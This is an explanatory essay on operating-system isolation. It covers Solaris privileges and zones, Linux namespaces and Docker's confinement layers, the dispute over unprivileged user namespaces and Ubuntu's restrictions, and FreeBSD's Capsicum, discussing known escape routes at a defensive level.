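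Some websites cannot work under this restriction because they use CGI, in which the server starts a separate program to produce a page. Apache's *mod_privileges*, an experimental module for Solaris, can allow or forbid starting such programs for each website on a server. It works only with versions of Apache that do not use threads.

An administrator who removes too many privileges from a program can turn on privilege debugging with `ppriv -D`, and the kernel will report the missing privilege on the program's terminal. This is easier than the `strace` method that Kerrisk suggested for Linux.

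Solaris 11.1 and later also let administrators limit some privileges to particular objects. The entry `{net_privaddr}:80/tcp` lets a server use port 80 but no other reserved TCP port, and `{file_dac_read}:/var/core/*` lets a program override read permissions only for files under `/var/core`. Linux capabilities have no such limit. Oracle uses the port rule in its Solaris 11.3 instructions for running Apache without any root processes.

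## Solaris Zones: separate environments on one kernel

In the early 2000s, many companies bought a separate server for each application and left most of its capacity idle. Price and Tucker, who worked on zones at Sun, cite an estimate from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory that typical data-centre servers were only 15–30% used. One customer bought two servers because two of its programs both required network port 80, even though neither needed much computing power.

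Zones let such programs share a server while each appears to have a Solaris system to itself. FreeBSD's jails had already done much the same for web hosting. Price and Tucker thought that jails and a similar Linux project left administrators with too much to assemble, and they wanted commercial software to run in a zone without changes. In a trial at Sun, one four-processor server ran six zones. The software in them included an Oracle database, two versions of the same web server and a reporting tool connected to corporate tax databases.

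Zones first appeared in a test release in early 2004, according to Oracle's *Solaris 10 What's New*. Sun also used the word "container", usually for a zone with resource limits. These containers are different from the Linux containers that came later.

### From a saved description to a running zone

Every Solaris 10 machine has a global zone, which works like a traditional Unix system. The root user in the global zone controls the hardware and all the other zones. Each of those zones has its own administrator, root password, system name and services.

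The kernel gives each running zone a number and stores it in the credentials of every process in that zone, so it can identify a process's zone with little overhead. Sun's developers also had to find data that the kernel kept once for the whole machine, such as its process-accounting settings, and give each zone its own copy. This was often easy, but the network code needed more extensive changes.

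An administrator in the global zone can create a zone named `lisa`, start it and enter it with four commands:

```
zonecfg -z lisa 'create; set zonepath=/aux0/lisa'
zoneadm -z lisa install
zoneadm -z lisa boot
zlogin lisa
```

The first command saves a description of the zone, in which only the directory is compulsory. The second fills that directory from software already on the machine. It does not copy the global zone's edited configuration files, such as its password file, but uses untouched originals that Solaris has set aside. A zone passes through these states:

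| State | What exists |
|---|---|
| Configured | A saved description of the zone's directory, addresses, devices and limits |
| Installed | The zone's own files on disk |
| Ready | Its mounts, network interfaces and devices, but no user processes |
| Running | Its `init` process, which starts the zone's services |
| Shutting down | User processes that the kernel has not yet ended |
| Down | Mounts and interfaces that the kernel has not yet removed |

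After the last state, the zone returns to the installed state and can boot again. The kernel never stops running, so a zone starts quickly. Galvin's independent account of the first release, *Solaris 10 containers* (2005), put every boot after the first at a few seconds.

### Processes

A process in an ordinary zone can see and signal only processes in the same zone. If it tries to signal a process elsewhere, the kernel returns the same error as if no such process existed. An intruder therefore cannot use the error to find out which process numbers other zones are using.

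Processes in the global zone can see those in every zone, because an administrator diagnosing a slow machine needs the complete list. Controlling processes in other zones requires a separate privilege, `proc_zone`, which only the global zone's root has by default. In Price and Tucker's example, a user with ID 1234 in the global zone cannot kill the processes of a user with the same ID in the zone `lisa`. FreeBSD did not protect jails from this kind of interference by default until version 15.0.

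Root in the global zone can accidentally stop processes in other zones. Many shutdown scripts use `pkill`, which stops every process with a given name. If root runs such a script in the global zone to stop one mail server, the script also stops the mail servers in all the other zones. Root can prevent this by dropping the `proc_zone` privilege first.

### Communication and network addresses

Two processes on a Unix machine can communicate without a network, for example by opening the same named pipe. Zones needed no new code to block this, because processes in different zones share no directory where both could find the pipe. System V IPC, an older family of facilities, uses numbered objects such as blocks of shared memory instead of files. The kernel marks each object with the zone of the process that created it and refuses access from other zones. Only the global zone's administrator can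 connect two zones in these ways.

Zones can still communicate over the network, as separate computers would. Each zone normally has at least one IP address, and only its own processes can send from that address or receive packets sent to it. Two zones can therefore both run a web server on port 80. By default, zones have no raw sockets, so root in one zone cannot forge packets that appear to come from another. `ping` works in a zone, unlike in a FreeBSD 4.0 jail, because Sun gave it a more limited form of network access.

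The kernel passes traffic directly between zones on the same machine. This is fast, but Price and Tucker admitted that existing firewall products could not inspect the traffic. An intruder who controlled one zone could therefore try to attack a service in another with no firewall in between.

Later versions also offer exclusive-IP zones. According to Tribblix's *ZONES(7)*, a manual page from a system based on illumos, such a zone has a network interface to itself and its own routing and packet filter. Its root user can also change the zone's address and send forged ARP packets, which mislead other machines about which computer has which address. Sharing the global zone's network code prevents both, but also prevents a zone from running its own packet filter.

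### Files

Each zone has its own root directory. The zone confines its processes to that directory much as `chroot` would, but it uses a separate mechanism, so programs inside the zone can still call `chroot` themselves.

A default zone in Solaris 10 holds few files of its own because it uses the global zone's `/usr`, `/lib`, `/sbin` and `/platform` through read-only loopback mounts, which make an existing directory appear in a second place. Gregg (2006) created a default zone, which needed 2,574 copied files and about 70 megabytes, and a zone with its own copy of the system, which needed 118,457 files and 2.9 gigabytes. Processes in different zones can also share one copy of a program's code in memory.

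Read-only mounts also limit damage, because an intruder with root in the zone cannot replace the programs in `/usr` with altered ones. The same restriction makes it hard for the zone's administrator to install software that belongs in `/usr`.

A zone's files are visible in the global zone's directory tree, under `/aux0/lisa` in the example. As with a jail, root in the zone could therefore create a setuid-root shell that an accomplice with an ordinary account outside the zone could run. To prevent this, Solaris requires the directory that contains the zone's root directory to belong to root and be closed to everyone else, whereas FreeBSD's manual only advises administrators to close the jail's directory.

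A tool that runs with full privileges in the global zone might also open a file that a zone's root user had prepared to mislead it. Price and Tucker therefore made sure that `zlogin` and the program that manages each zone never open files inside a zone.

### Devices

Device drivers vary so much that no single rule makes them safe. For example, writing to `/dev/null` does nothing, while writing to `/dev/kmem` alters the kernel's memory. By default, Solaris puts only a small set of devices in a zone, and Sun's developers examined and tested each of them. The developers discouraged administrators from adding a physical disk and recommended assigning a file system instead, because file system operations are more uniform and easier to audit.

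A zone's root user cannot create device nodes, but might try to import one from a network file server he controls. If that server held a node with the same device numbers as `/dev/kmem`, mounting its files in the zone could expose the kernel's memory. Solaris prevents this by adding the `nodevices` option to every mount that a zone makes, which stops processes from opening any device node on the mounted file system.

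The zone's `/dev` directory needs protection too, since software in the global zone manages it. Solaris builds the directory outside the zone's file tree and mounts it inside. The zone's root user can change the owners and permissions of the device nodes but cannot add, remove or rename them.

### Crossing the boundary with zlogin

The `zlogin` command lets the global administrator start a shell inside a zone without a password. Moving a process into a zone was one of the harder parts of implementing zones, because a process inherits much from its parent. The kernel has to clean the process's credentials, privileges, session and group numbers, and the settings for saving its memory after a crash, so that information or power from the global zone doesn't leak into the zone.

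The new shell's real parent is a process that must not be visible inside the zone, so the kernel reports `zsched`, the process at the top of the zone's process tree, as the parent. Signals that the global administrator sends into a zone also appear to come from `zsched`.

### Two layers of protection

Price and Tucker call the design "double-hulled". The first hull is the zone's separate view of files, processes and addresses. The second is a reduced set of privileges that no process in the zone can exceed, so the all-privileges rule always stops these processes from writing to `/dev/kmem`. Without the `nodevices` option, the imported device node would have got past the first hull but not the second. Both hulls are checks in the same kernel, so an attacker who can run code in the kernel can bypass both.

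In Sun's first release, administrators could not change a zone's privilege set. Since the November 2006 update, they can change it with the `limitpriv` property, within the limits that Oracle lists for Solaris 10.

| Status in a zone | Examples | What they permit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | `proc_setid`, `file_dac_write`, `net_privaddr` | Changing user IDs, overriding file permissions, using reserved ports |
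| Optional | `sys_time`, `dtrace_user` | Setting the clock, tracing programs |
| Required | `proc_fork`, `proc_exec`, `sys_mount` | Starting `init` and mounting the zone's files |
| Prohibited | `proc_zone`, `sys_devices`, `dtrace_kernel` | Controlling other zones, managing devices, tracing the kernel |

The default set includes powers that are dangerous on an undivided system but safer in a zone, as in a jail, because they apply only to the zone's own files and processes. `sys_time` would affect other zones too, because all zones share one clock. Oracle (2014) warns that adding to the default set may let processes in one zone affect those in another by controlling something global.

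Price and Tucker had hoped that administrators would create special-purpose zones by removing every privilege that a zone's one service didn't need. But administrators cannot remove the required group of privileges from a zone. For example, a zone must keep `proc_exec`, although a web server inside it can give that privilege up.

STIG Viewer's *Solaris 11 X86 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), a copy of a checklist for US military systems, treats any `limitpriv` setting other than the default as a fault. The rule is easy to check and prevents careless additions of privileges. Read literally, it also penalises a zone with fewer privileges than the default, so it discourages a restriction that the mechanism was meant to allow.

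### Sun's contest and the claim of no escape

During development, Sun held a contest in which employees with a zone's root password tried to read a secret file in the global zone. The engineers had otherwise locked down the machine. The first successful attacker needed only a few hours and used a method that the engineers already knew about but had considered very obscure. Price and Tucker concede that they had underestimated their opponents. They added protections, including the `nodevices` option, against every method that the contestants found.

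The second layer of protection did better than the first, since it usually stopped attackers who had read the file from doing further harm. "Usually" implies that some succeeded, and contestants may have had little reason to continue once they had read the file. For a company that keeps confidential records in another zone, an attacker reading them would already be a serious failure.

Price and Tucker nonetheless write in the same paper that "the zone is not escapable". In context, they are referring to the zone's root directory, which they compare with `chroot` and the well-known ways to escape it. The claim can be true in that sense even though the trial zone was breached. For instance, a process that opens a device node for the machine's disk can read the global zone's files without leaving its own directory tree. In 2005, Galvin made the broader claim that root in a zone could not get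 out to read or change anything in the global zone or the other zones, but he reported no test of it. The contest supports the weaker claim that Sun had closed the routes its own employees found.

### Sharing the processor and memory

Zones that cannot see each other still compete for the same machine, and Sun let administrators divide its processors in two ways.

With the fair-share scheduler, the administrator gives each zone a number of shares. Price and Tucker describe four zones with seven shares in total. If all are busy, a zone with one share gets one seventh of the processor time and a zone with two shares gets two sevenths. Idle zones do not count, so if only those two are busy, they get one third and two thirds. Each zone's own administrator can divide the zone's portion among the programs inside it.

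Resource pools instead reserve whole processors. In Gregg's example, a machine with eight processors reserves two for the first zone, two for the second and one for the third, leaving three for everything else. A busy zone cannot use processors in its neighbours' pools, even when they are idle. Gregg notes that this may still suit departments that share the cost of a server, or a company whose software supplier charges by the processor. Solaris can also move processors between pools as demand changes, within limits that the administrator sets.

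Price and Tucker argued that a consolidated server must protect its workloads from exhaustion of processor time, memory and swap space (disk space used when memory runs short). The first release did not meet that standard. Galvin found that administrators could manage only processor shares by zone, and that one zone could use up all the machine's virtual memory. In 2006, Gregg described a partial remedy, a service that caps the memory of a chosen group of processes. A zone could also fill the whole machine's process table, which developers addressed in June 2010 by adding a limit on the number of processes in each zone.

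### Speed

Price and Tucker measured four kinds of work inside a zone and compared each with the same work outside.

| Workload | Speed in a zone, relative to no zone |
|---|---|
| Java | 99.6% |
| Time-sharing | 96.0% |
| Networking | 100.3% |
| Database | 97.8% |

The paper attributes most of the 4% loss in the time-sharing test to reading commands and libraries through loopback mounts. It does not explain the smaller loss for the database. The slight gain in networking is probably chance variation, though the paper does not show how much the results varied between runs.

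Sun was measuring its own product, so these figures need some caution. Small losses are still plausible, because a program in a zone makes its system calls directly to the machine's only kernel. Sun also ran several applications at once in separate zones, dividing the processors by shares or pools, and each ran at least as fast as it had on a system of its own.

### Zones with other software

In the first release, every zone had to run the same version of Solaris as the global zone, and a change to the kernel affected them all. Galvin concluded that it made little sense to keep development, testing and production zones for one application on the same machine, because the testers might need to try a new kernel patch before the other zones received it.

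Branded zones relaxed this by letting a zone hold different software from the global zone. Sun's early marketing had promised that zones would run Linux programs, but Galvin found in 2005 that they could not. Victor Burns, an engineer at Texas Instruments, writes in his article *Solaris-Zones* that support arrived in August 2007. A translation layer redirects system calls from Linux programs in such a zone to the Solaris kernel.

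Burns installed Red Hat Enterprise Linux 3 this way. Its login screen showed Linux kernel 2.4.21, although no Linux kernel was running. Without one, a zone could not freely load Linux drivers or other kernel modules, and only some Linux distributions worked. Another brand lets a Solaris 11 machine run a zone with Solaris 10 software, which helps companies that cannot yet update an old application.

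### Immutable zones

Solaris 11 introduced immutable zones in November 2011. An intruder with root in an ordinary zone can alter its configuration or leave a program that starts at the next boot. An immutable zone has a largely read-only file system, which the kernel enforces even against processes with all the privileges available in the zone (Oracle, 2014). The administrator picks one of several profiles, and Oracle's *Setting the MWAC Security Policy* describes three of them for ordinary zones.

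| Profile | What processes in the zone can still change |
|---|---|
| `strict` | Nothing on the root file system, so logs must go to another machine |
| `fixed-configuration` | Most of `/var`, which holds logs and other working data |
| `flexible-configuration` | `/etc`, root's home directory and `/var` |

None of these profiles lets the zone install software packages. Oracle considers the flexible profile closest to the Solaris 10 zone that shares the global zone's `/usr`.

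Oracle's *History of the Immutable (ROZR) Zones* acknowledges that in the first versions, an administrator inside the zone could always change the settings of background services. Such changes could considerably alter how the system behaved. Solaris keeps these settings in a database, and changes to it were permanent under the flexible profile. Under stricter profiles, Solaris made a temporary copy of the database, so changes lasted only until the next reboot.

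Solaris 11.4 closed this gap by accepting lasting changes to the database only from the Trusted Path, a protected mode for maintenance that an administrator normally enters from the machine's console or through a special option of `zlogin`. A service can also run on the Trusted Path, so a company can let an automatic update tool change the system while denying the same power to someone who logs in as root. An immutable zone makes it harder for an intruder to set up lasting access, but it does not stop them from running code in memory or stealing data that the zone can read.

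### Kernel zones

Oracle added kernel zones in Solaris 11.2. Unlike ordinary zones, each one runs a separate kernel in its own address space, according to *solaris-kz*, Oracle's manual page for them. That kernel can be a different version from the host's, and ordinary zones can run inside a kernel zone. Having a separate kernel resolves Galvin's complaint about testing kernel patches. It also means that a flaw in the guest's kernel does not by itself give an intruder control of the host, though the software that separates the two could also have flaws.

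An administrator still uses `zonecfg`, `zoneadm` and `zlogin`, but a kernel zone is more like a virtual machine than like the zones of 2005, so it loses some of the savings in memory and maintenance. An ordinary zone can share the global zone's memory, whereas each kernel zone requires a fixed amount (Oracle, 2014). A kernel zone also has its own software packages and process table, so the administrator has another complete system to maintain.

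### Zones in 2026

Oracle still maintains Solaris 11.4 for paying customers. Oracle (2026) listed a new feature for managing the memory of kernel zones in its January update. *Solaris 11.4 SRU95 released* (Holwerda, 2026) reported that a September update mostly brought newer versions of bundled software. *Solaris*, a page of reader-submitted news on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, gives 2037 as the end of support.

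Zones also continue in illumos, which took over the open-source Solaris code after Oracle stopped developing it in public. OmniOS, a server system built on illumos, still supports zones that run Linux programs. Its May 2026 release made one more Linux file under `/proc` available in them, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск дистрибутива OmniOS CE r151058, построенного на технологиях OpenSolaris*.

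## Linux containers: capabilities combined with namespaces

A Linux container is a group of processes that a container runtime has started under several separate restrictions. The kernel keeps no record that these restrictions belong together, so Linux has no single kernel object that corresponds to a FreeBSD jail or a Solaris zone.

Linux had complete virtual servers early on, but only through Linux-VServer and OpenVZ, sets of patches to the main kernel that a hosting company had to apply to its own copy of the source. Docker, whose software made Linux containers popular, describes namespaces as an attempt to rebuild OpenVZ's features in a form that the main kernel could include. OpenVZ came out in 2005, and Docker says namespaces were added between Linux 2.6.15 and 2.6.26, which was released in July 2008. That range excludes mount namespaces, which are older, and the later change that opened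 user namespaces to ordinary users.

### The separate parts

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much of the machine's resources a group of processes can use.

| Linux part | What it gives a group of processes | Nearest equivalent in jails and zones |
|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | Its own arrangement of mounted file systems | The directory of a jail or zone |
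| Process ID namespace | Its own process numbers, with no view of processes outside | The rule against seeing or signalling outside processes |
| Network namespace | Its own interfaces, addresses, routes and ports | A VNET jail or an exclusive-IP zone |
| User namespace | Its own user IDs and its own capabilities | None |
| Cgroup | Limits on processor time, memory and disk traffic | RCTL rules, processor shares and resource pools |

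The runtime has to configure the new namespaces. A new mount namespace starts as a copy of the old one, so the runtime must put the container's own file tree in place and detach the host's. A new network namespace starts with no connections, so Docker gives the container a virtual network interface and joins it to a bridge on the host. Containers are then connected like computers on the same Ethernet switch and can reach each other unless an administrator prevents it.

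Because the parts are separate, a runtime can also leave one out. Two containers can have separate files but share a network namespace, so that a web server in one reaches a helper in the other at 127.0.0.1. But if a runtime omits a part by mistake, the kernel can't detect the omission, because it has no definition of a container to check against.

According to Docker, cgroups are meant to stop a container from bringing down the machine by exhausting its memory or processor time. They do not keep one container from accessing another's data. The kernel has had them since Linux 2.6.24.

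### Root inside, an ordinary user outside

User namespaces add what a capability bit lacks, a limit on which objects an operation may touch.

Every process belongs to exactly one user namespace, and every namespace of another type is owned by the user namespace of the process that created it. When a process attempts a privileged operation on an object, the kernel finds the namespace that governs the object and then the user namespace that owns that namespace. The operation succeeds only if the process has the required capability in that user namespace. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a process that creates a user namespace and moves into it starts with every capability there and has none in the namespace it left, even if it was root. A capability that a process has in its own user namespace also applies in all descendant user namespaces, but never in ancestor ones.

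User IDs work in a similar way. Each user namespace has a map, which someone may write only once, from the IDs used inside to those used outside. Suppose that the map of a container contains this line:

```
0 100000 65536
```

The first number is the first ID inside the container, the second is the matching ID outside, and the third is the length of the range. User 0 in the container is therefore user 100000 on the host, user 1 is 100001, and so on. If the container's root creates a file, the host records user 100000 as its owner.

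If the container's root reaches the host's password file, the kernel compares the process's host user ID, 100000, with the file owner's ID, 0, and treats the process as an unrelated user. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE does not help, because it works only on files whose owner and group both have an ID inside the namespace. The host's root has no ID there, so a listing inside the container shows the owner as 65534, the number used for any unmapped ID. The kernel also ignores the setuid bit on a program whose owner or group is unmapped.

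Jails and the host use the same user IDs, so a jail's root could prepare a setuid-root shell for an accomplice outside. With the map above, a shell that the container's root makes setuid belongs to user 100000 on the host, and an accomplice who runs it gains only that user's rights. An administrator can also give each container a different range, so that the root users of two containers map to different host users.

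The kernel restricts which IDs a process can map. A process with CAP_SETUID in the parent namespace can map any IDs that exist there. An ordinary user can map only their own ID, so user 1000 can become root inside the namespace with the line `0 1000 1` but cannot create any other accounts there. Containers that run without root therefore rely on a privileged helper, `newuidmap`, to map a range of IDs that the administrator has reserved for the user.

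### A network interface and the system clock

In the container above, a process runs as user 0 and holds CAP_NET_ADMIN, which permits changes to network settings. The runtime created the user namespace before the network namespace, so the container's user namespace owns its network namespace. When the process tries to turn off `eth0`, the container's virtual interface, the kernel checks whether the process holds CAP_NET_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns the interface's network namespace. It does, so the kernel turns the interface off.

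The host's physical network interface belongs to the initial network namespace, which the initial user namespace owns. The process has no capabilities in that user namespace. Normally it cannot even refer to that interface, because its own network namespace does not contain it. If the runtime had left the container in the host's network namespace, the process could see the interface but could not turn it off.

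Setting the system clock requires CAP_SYS_TIME, which the process does not hold. Giving it that capability inside the container would still not let it set the clock. The machine has one calendar clock, which no type of namespace isolates, so the kernel checks for CAP_SYS_TIME in the initial user namespace. It also checks there for the capabilities needed to load kernel modules and create device nodes.

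| Request from root in the container | Capability required | User namespace that the kernel checks | Result if root holds every capability inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the container's network interface | CAP_NET_ADMIN | The container's | Allowed |
| Change the host's network interface | CAP_NET_ADMIN | The initial one | Refused |
| Set the clock | CAP_SYS_TIME | The initial one | Refused |
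| Load a kernel module | CAP_SYS_MODULE | The initial one | Refused |
| Mount a temporary file system held in memory | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | The container's | Allowed |
| Mount a disk | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | The initial one | Refused |

The last two rows separate safe mounts from dangerous ones, as Hallyn had wanted. Root in a user namespace can mount a directory in a second place, and it can mount a few types of file system that the kernel developers have approved individually. One of the latest is overlayfs, which combines several directories into one and was approved in Linux 5.11. Disk file systems are still not approved because a disk image can be malicious, as Hallyn had warned.

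### A default Docker container

Docker has supported user namespaces since version 1.10, but according to its documentation, the feature is "not enabled by default". Root in an ordinary Docker container is therefore also user 0 on the host, and its capabilities apply in the initial user namespace. For example, an old Red Hat guide shows how to add CAP_SYS_TIME to a container so that it can run a time server. Because the container has no user namespace of its own, the server sets the whole machine's clock.

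Protection then depends on the namespaces of other types and on three further layers.

The first is a reduced set of capabilities. Docker drops everything except a list of exceptions, which has long had fourteen entries:

| Purpose | Capabilities kept |
|---|---|
| Files | CAP_CHOWN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_FOWNER, CAP_FSETID, CAP_MKNOD, CAP_SETFCAP |
| Users and processes | CAP_SETUID, CAP_SETGID, CAP_SETPCAP, CAP_KILL, CAP_SYS_CHROOT |
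| Network | CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, CAP_NET_RAW |
| Logging | CAP_AUDIT_WRITE |

By default, Docker drops capabilities including CAP_SYS_ADMIN, CAP_NET_ADMIN, CAP_SYS_MODULE and CAP_SYS_TIME. It keeps CAP_SETUID and CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which Spengler classed as root-equivalent. Like the default privileges of a Solaris zone, these are tolerable only because the container has a limited view of files and processes. Docker advises users to remove every capability their program does not need, but the default has to suit software that changes file owners and switches accounts as it starts.

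The next layer is a system-call filter, which makes the kernel refuse certain system calls whatever capabilities the process has. Docker says its default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls and calls it "moderately protective".

| Reason for blocking | Examples |
|---|---|
| The object has no namespace | Setting the clock, using the kernel's store of keys |
| A dropped capability already blocks the call | `mount`, `reboot`, loading kernel modules |
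| Attackers have used the call to escape | `open_by_handle_at`, which opens a file without looking up its path |
| The code behind the call has had serious flaws | `io_uring`, a fast interface for input and output |
| The call would create new namespaces | `unshare`, and `clone` with certain options |

Much of this filtering duplicates the capability checks, which is useful if an administrator adds a capability carelessly or the kernel omits a check. User namespaces are an exception because any process may create one without a capability, so a default container relies on the filter to prevent it. In 2026 Docker also blocked a type of socket that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic code, in response to a flaw known as Copy Fail that let a process gain privilege inside a container.

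The last layer is AppArmor or SELinux, kernel security systems that let an administrator set rules for what particular programs may do. According to an older edition of Docker's documentation, Docker loads an AppArmor profile called `docker-default` and applies it to containers but not to its own background service. Red Hat supplies SELinux rules for the same purpose. Docker describes such rules as an extra safety net that overlaps greatly with capabilities.

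Docker's background service runs as root unless an administrator has chosen rootless mode. Any user allowed to send it commands can start a container with the host's entire file tree mounted at `/host`, and then change any file on the machine. Permission to use the service is therefore equivalent to root access, however well Docker confines its containers.

Podman, a similar tool, has no such service. When an ordinary user starts a container, Podman has to use a user namespace, because the user lacks the capabilities needed to create the other namespaces. Root in that container is the user who started it.

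### What the privileged option removes

Docker has the `--privileged` option for software that cannot work under these restrictions, such as a tool that manages the machine's hardware or starts containers of its own.

| Layer | Default container | With `--privileged` |
|---|---|---|
| Mount, process and network namespaces | New | New |
| Capabilities | Fourteen | All |
| System-call filter | On | Off |
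| AppArmor profile or SELinux label | On | Off |
| Devices | A few harmless ones | All of the host's |
| User namespace | The host's | The host's |

The container still has its own files, process list and network, but its namespaces no longer protect the host. Its root user now has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the initial user namespace and a device node for the host's disk. An intruder can mount the disk inside the container, add an account to the host's password file and log in to the host.

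When an ordinary user starts a container with Podman, the same option is far less dangerous to the host. It grants all capabilities, but only inside the user's own namespace. Outside that namespace, the container has no more rights than the user.

### The dispute over ordinary users

Since Linux 3.8, any user can create a user namespace and, as root inside it, create namespaces of the other types. This lets a program build a sandbox without a setuid-root helper. The designers thought this was safe because, although Unix reserved `chroot` for root to protect setuid-root programs, such a program inside a user namespace can grant at most root in that namespace.

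Early user namespaces let some users open files that group permissions were meant to deny them. An administrator can shut a group out of a file by giving it fewer permissions than everyone else, but this works only if members cannot leave the group. Leaving had always required privilege, and the designers missed that file permissions relied on this. Any user had that privilege in a new user namespace, so a member could drop the group and open the file. Linux 3.19 fixed this by requiring ordinary users to give up the ability to change groups before writing the group map.

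The lasting objection to user namespaces concerns flaws in the kernel. Openwall (2025) quotes the grsecurity developers as writing that user namespaces "greatly increased kernel attack surface" by exposing code that had seen little scrutiny. The code for configuring a packet filter, for instance, was written on the assumption that only root would call it. An ordinary user who can create namespaces can now call it too, and he has far more to gain than root from exploiting any error that corrupts memory, because the code runs in the host's kernel even if the filter he is configuring affects only his own network namespace.

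*Landlock* (Noack, 2026) quotes Mickaël Salaün, the developer of the Landlock sandboxing feature, on four flaws from 2022 and 2023. Two were in the packet filter, one was in the code that reads mount options, and one was in cgroups. In each case, the attacker created a user namespace to obtain capabilities, then another namespace in which to use them against the faulty code.

Edera, a company that sells a rival way to isolate containers, tried 40 kernel operations from inside an unprivileged container. It could reach 8 of them without user namespaces and 27 with them. Edera reports this as a 262% increase, but the counts give about 238%. The company chose the operations, and being able to reach one doesn't mean it has a flaw, so the test is better evidence that user namespaces expose more of the kernel than of how much they increase the risk. Eric Biederman, who did much of the work on user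 namespaces, acknowledged in a May 2024 message that they "undoubtedly" enlarge the attack surface for unprivileged users, and considered only the extent and seriousness debatable.

Both sides can be right because they have different failures in mind. iximiuz Labs lists three ways out of a container: an operator's mistake, a flaw in the runtime and a flaw in the kernel. User namespaces help with the first two, since a process that escapes is probably an ordinary user on the host. They do not help with a kernel flaw and can make an escape through one more likely.

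An administrator can also keep most of the benefit of user namespaces while avoiding most of the exposure. A runtime that has mapped a container's root to user 100000 can still drop CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_NET_ADMIN and block the creation of further namespaces, which puts much of the newly exposed kernel code out of reach again. This does not solve the problem on desktop computers, where browsers and other programs create their own sandboxes and need the same powers that an attacker wants.

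### Restrictions in Linux distributions

Debian added a switch to its kernel that stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces, and other distributions copied it. A contributor to a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2024) believed, from secondhand information, that the main kernel's developers had already rejected the patches for it. Debian kept the restriction on by default until Debian 11 in 2021. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* calls the switch a "big hammer" fit only for emergencies, because it breaks desktop environments, container runtimes and Flatpak, a system for installing desktop applications in sandboxes.

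Ubuntu therefore tried to restrict user namespaces program by program. According to its security documentation, it introduced an AppArmor-based restriction in version 23.10 and turned it on by default in 24.04. A program with a suitable profile can use user namespaces as before, but according to a message archived by Openwall (2024), any other program gets a default profile that prevents it from using capabilities inside the namespace.

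General-purpose tools are hard to fit into this scheme. Bubblewrap, a small program that starts other programs in sandboxes, has a legitimate use for user namespaces, but it will start any program, so a profile for it would let every program use them. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* records that the developers therefore planned no profile for it in 24.04. Ubuntu did supply a broad profile for BusyBox, which includes a command shell and comes with every standard installation.

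*Qualys TRU Discovers Three Bypasses of Ubuntu Unprivileged User Namespace Restrictions* (Abbasi, 2025) reports three ways around the restriction, one of them through BusyBox. Ubuntu replied that these were limitations, not vulnerabilities, because a user who bypasses the restriction gains only what most other distributions allow everyone. That is accurate, but the restriction exists to withhold that access, and an attacker who already has a shell on the machine is the person most likely to know the bypasses. The restriction protects better against an intruder who controls a single confined program and cannot start a shell.

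The stricter setting that Ubuntu had promised for later releases reached users in version 26.04. In Linux Containers' *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a server administrator found that software updates hung inside his containers, and that processes unable to stop their children gradually used up the memory. The setting is off in the main kernel and in other distributions because it breaks most container managers that rely on user namespaces. LXD, a container manager from the company behind Ubuntu, turns it off at startup, and packages of the related Incus began to do the same in April 2026. One participant complained that running containers now meant accepting less security for the whole system. Ubuntu also switched off the main restriction in the trial version of 25.10 that runs from a USB stick, after parts of the desktop failed to start their sandboxes (Ubuntu's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*).

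The restriction also depends on AppArmor, which is itself kernel code. Johansen (2026) announced in March, in *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately*, that a Qualys audit had found several flaws in AppArmor. At least one let a local user gain privileges, and the only complete fixes were updating the kernel or running without AppArmor.

Two months later, a pair of kernel flaws called Dirty Frag tested Ubuntu's policy. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) describes an attack that tries two routes to root. One needs a user namespace, and Ubuntu's restriction blocked it. The other works without one but relies on a networking module that most distributions leave out and Ubuntu loads by default, so the attacker still became root on Ubuntu. The attack also worked on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1, whose default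 build lacks that module, so that release presumably still lets ordinary users create user namespaces.

Salaün proposed a finer control in March 2026. His patches to Landlock would let a program limit which types of namespace it and its children may enter and which capabilities they may use. Container runtimes already filter the calls that create namespaces, but a filter cannot read the options of the newest call, `clone3`, so they have to block it entirely. Günther Noack, reviewing the patches, asked why the limit on capabilities was also needed, since a process that cannot create a user namespace or gain privilege from a program file cannot acquire capabilities. The reply in LKML's *Landlock* was that blocking every user namespace would protect the kernel but make the features that depend on those namespaces unusable.

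## Restrictions that an ordinary program can place on itself

A jail or a zone confines a whole environment, but each program inside it still has all the rights of the user who starts it. A picture viewer needs only the picture it is showing, but it can also read the user's private keys and send them over the network. An attacker who takes over the viewer with a malformed picture can do the same.

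In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) present a way for FreeBSD programs to give up such rights themselves. They argue that file permissions protect users from each other and administrators' policies protect the system, but that neither suits a single program handling data from many sources for one user. In *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, Anderson (2017) adds that users often need finer control than operating systems have offered, for example to share a single contact.

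Tinnes and Evans (2009), in *Security In-Depth for Linux Software*, define sandboxing as a program restricting itself, in its own code, without administrative authority. They assume that an attacker already controls the process, so giving up a right is useless if the process can take it back. At the time, most of the Linux facilities they reviewed either could only reduce root's power or required root to use them. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, therefore had to start its Linux sandbox with a setuid-root helper, running code as root before it could give up an ordinary user's rights.

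### Capsicum

A Unix process usually reaches things by name, using a file path, a process number or a network address. Capsicum, which was released in FreeBSD 9.0, lets a process give up the use of these names with one system call, `cap_enter`. The call puts the process in capability mode, which it cannot leave and which all its descendants inherit. The process can then use only the file descriptors it holds, which serve as object capabilities, and any that another process sends it.

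Suppose descriptor 4 refers to the directory `/lib`. The process can open `libc.so.7` relative to that descriptor, but the kernel refuses `/etc/passwd` and `../etc/passwd`. The 2010 design refused every path containing `..`, even a harmless one, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and escape, much as processes used to escape from `chroot`.

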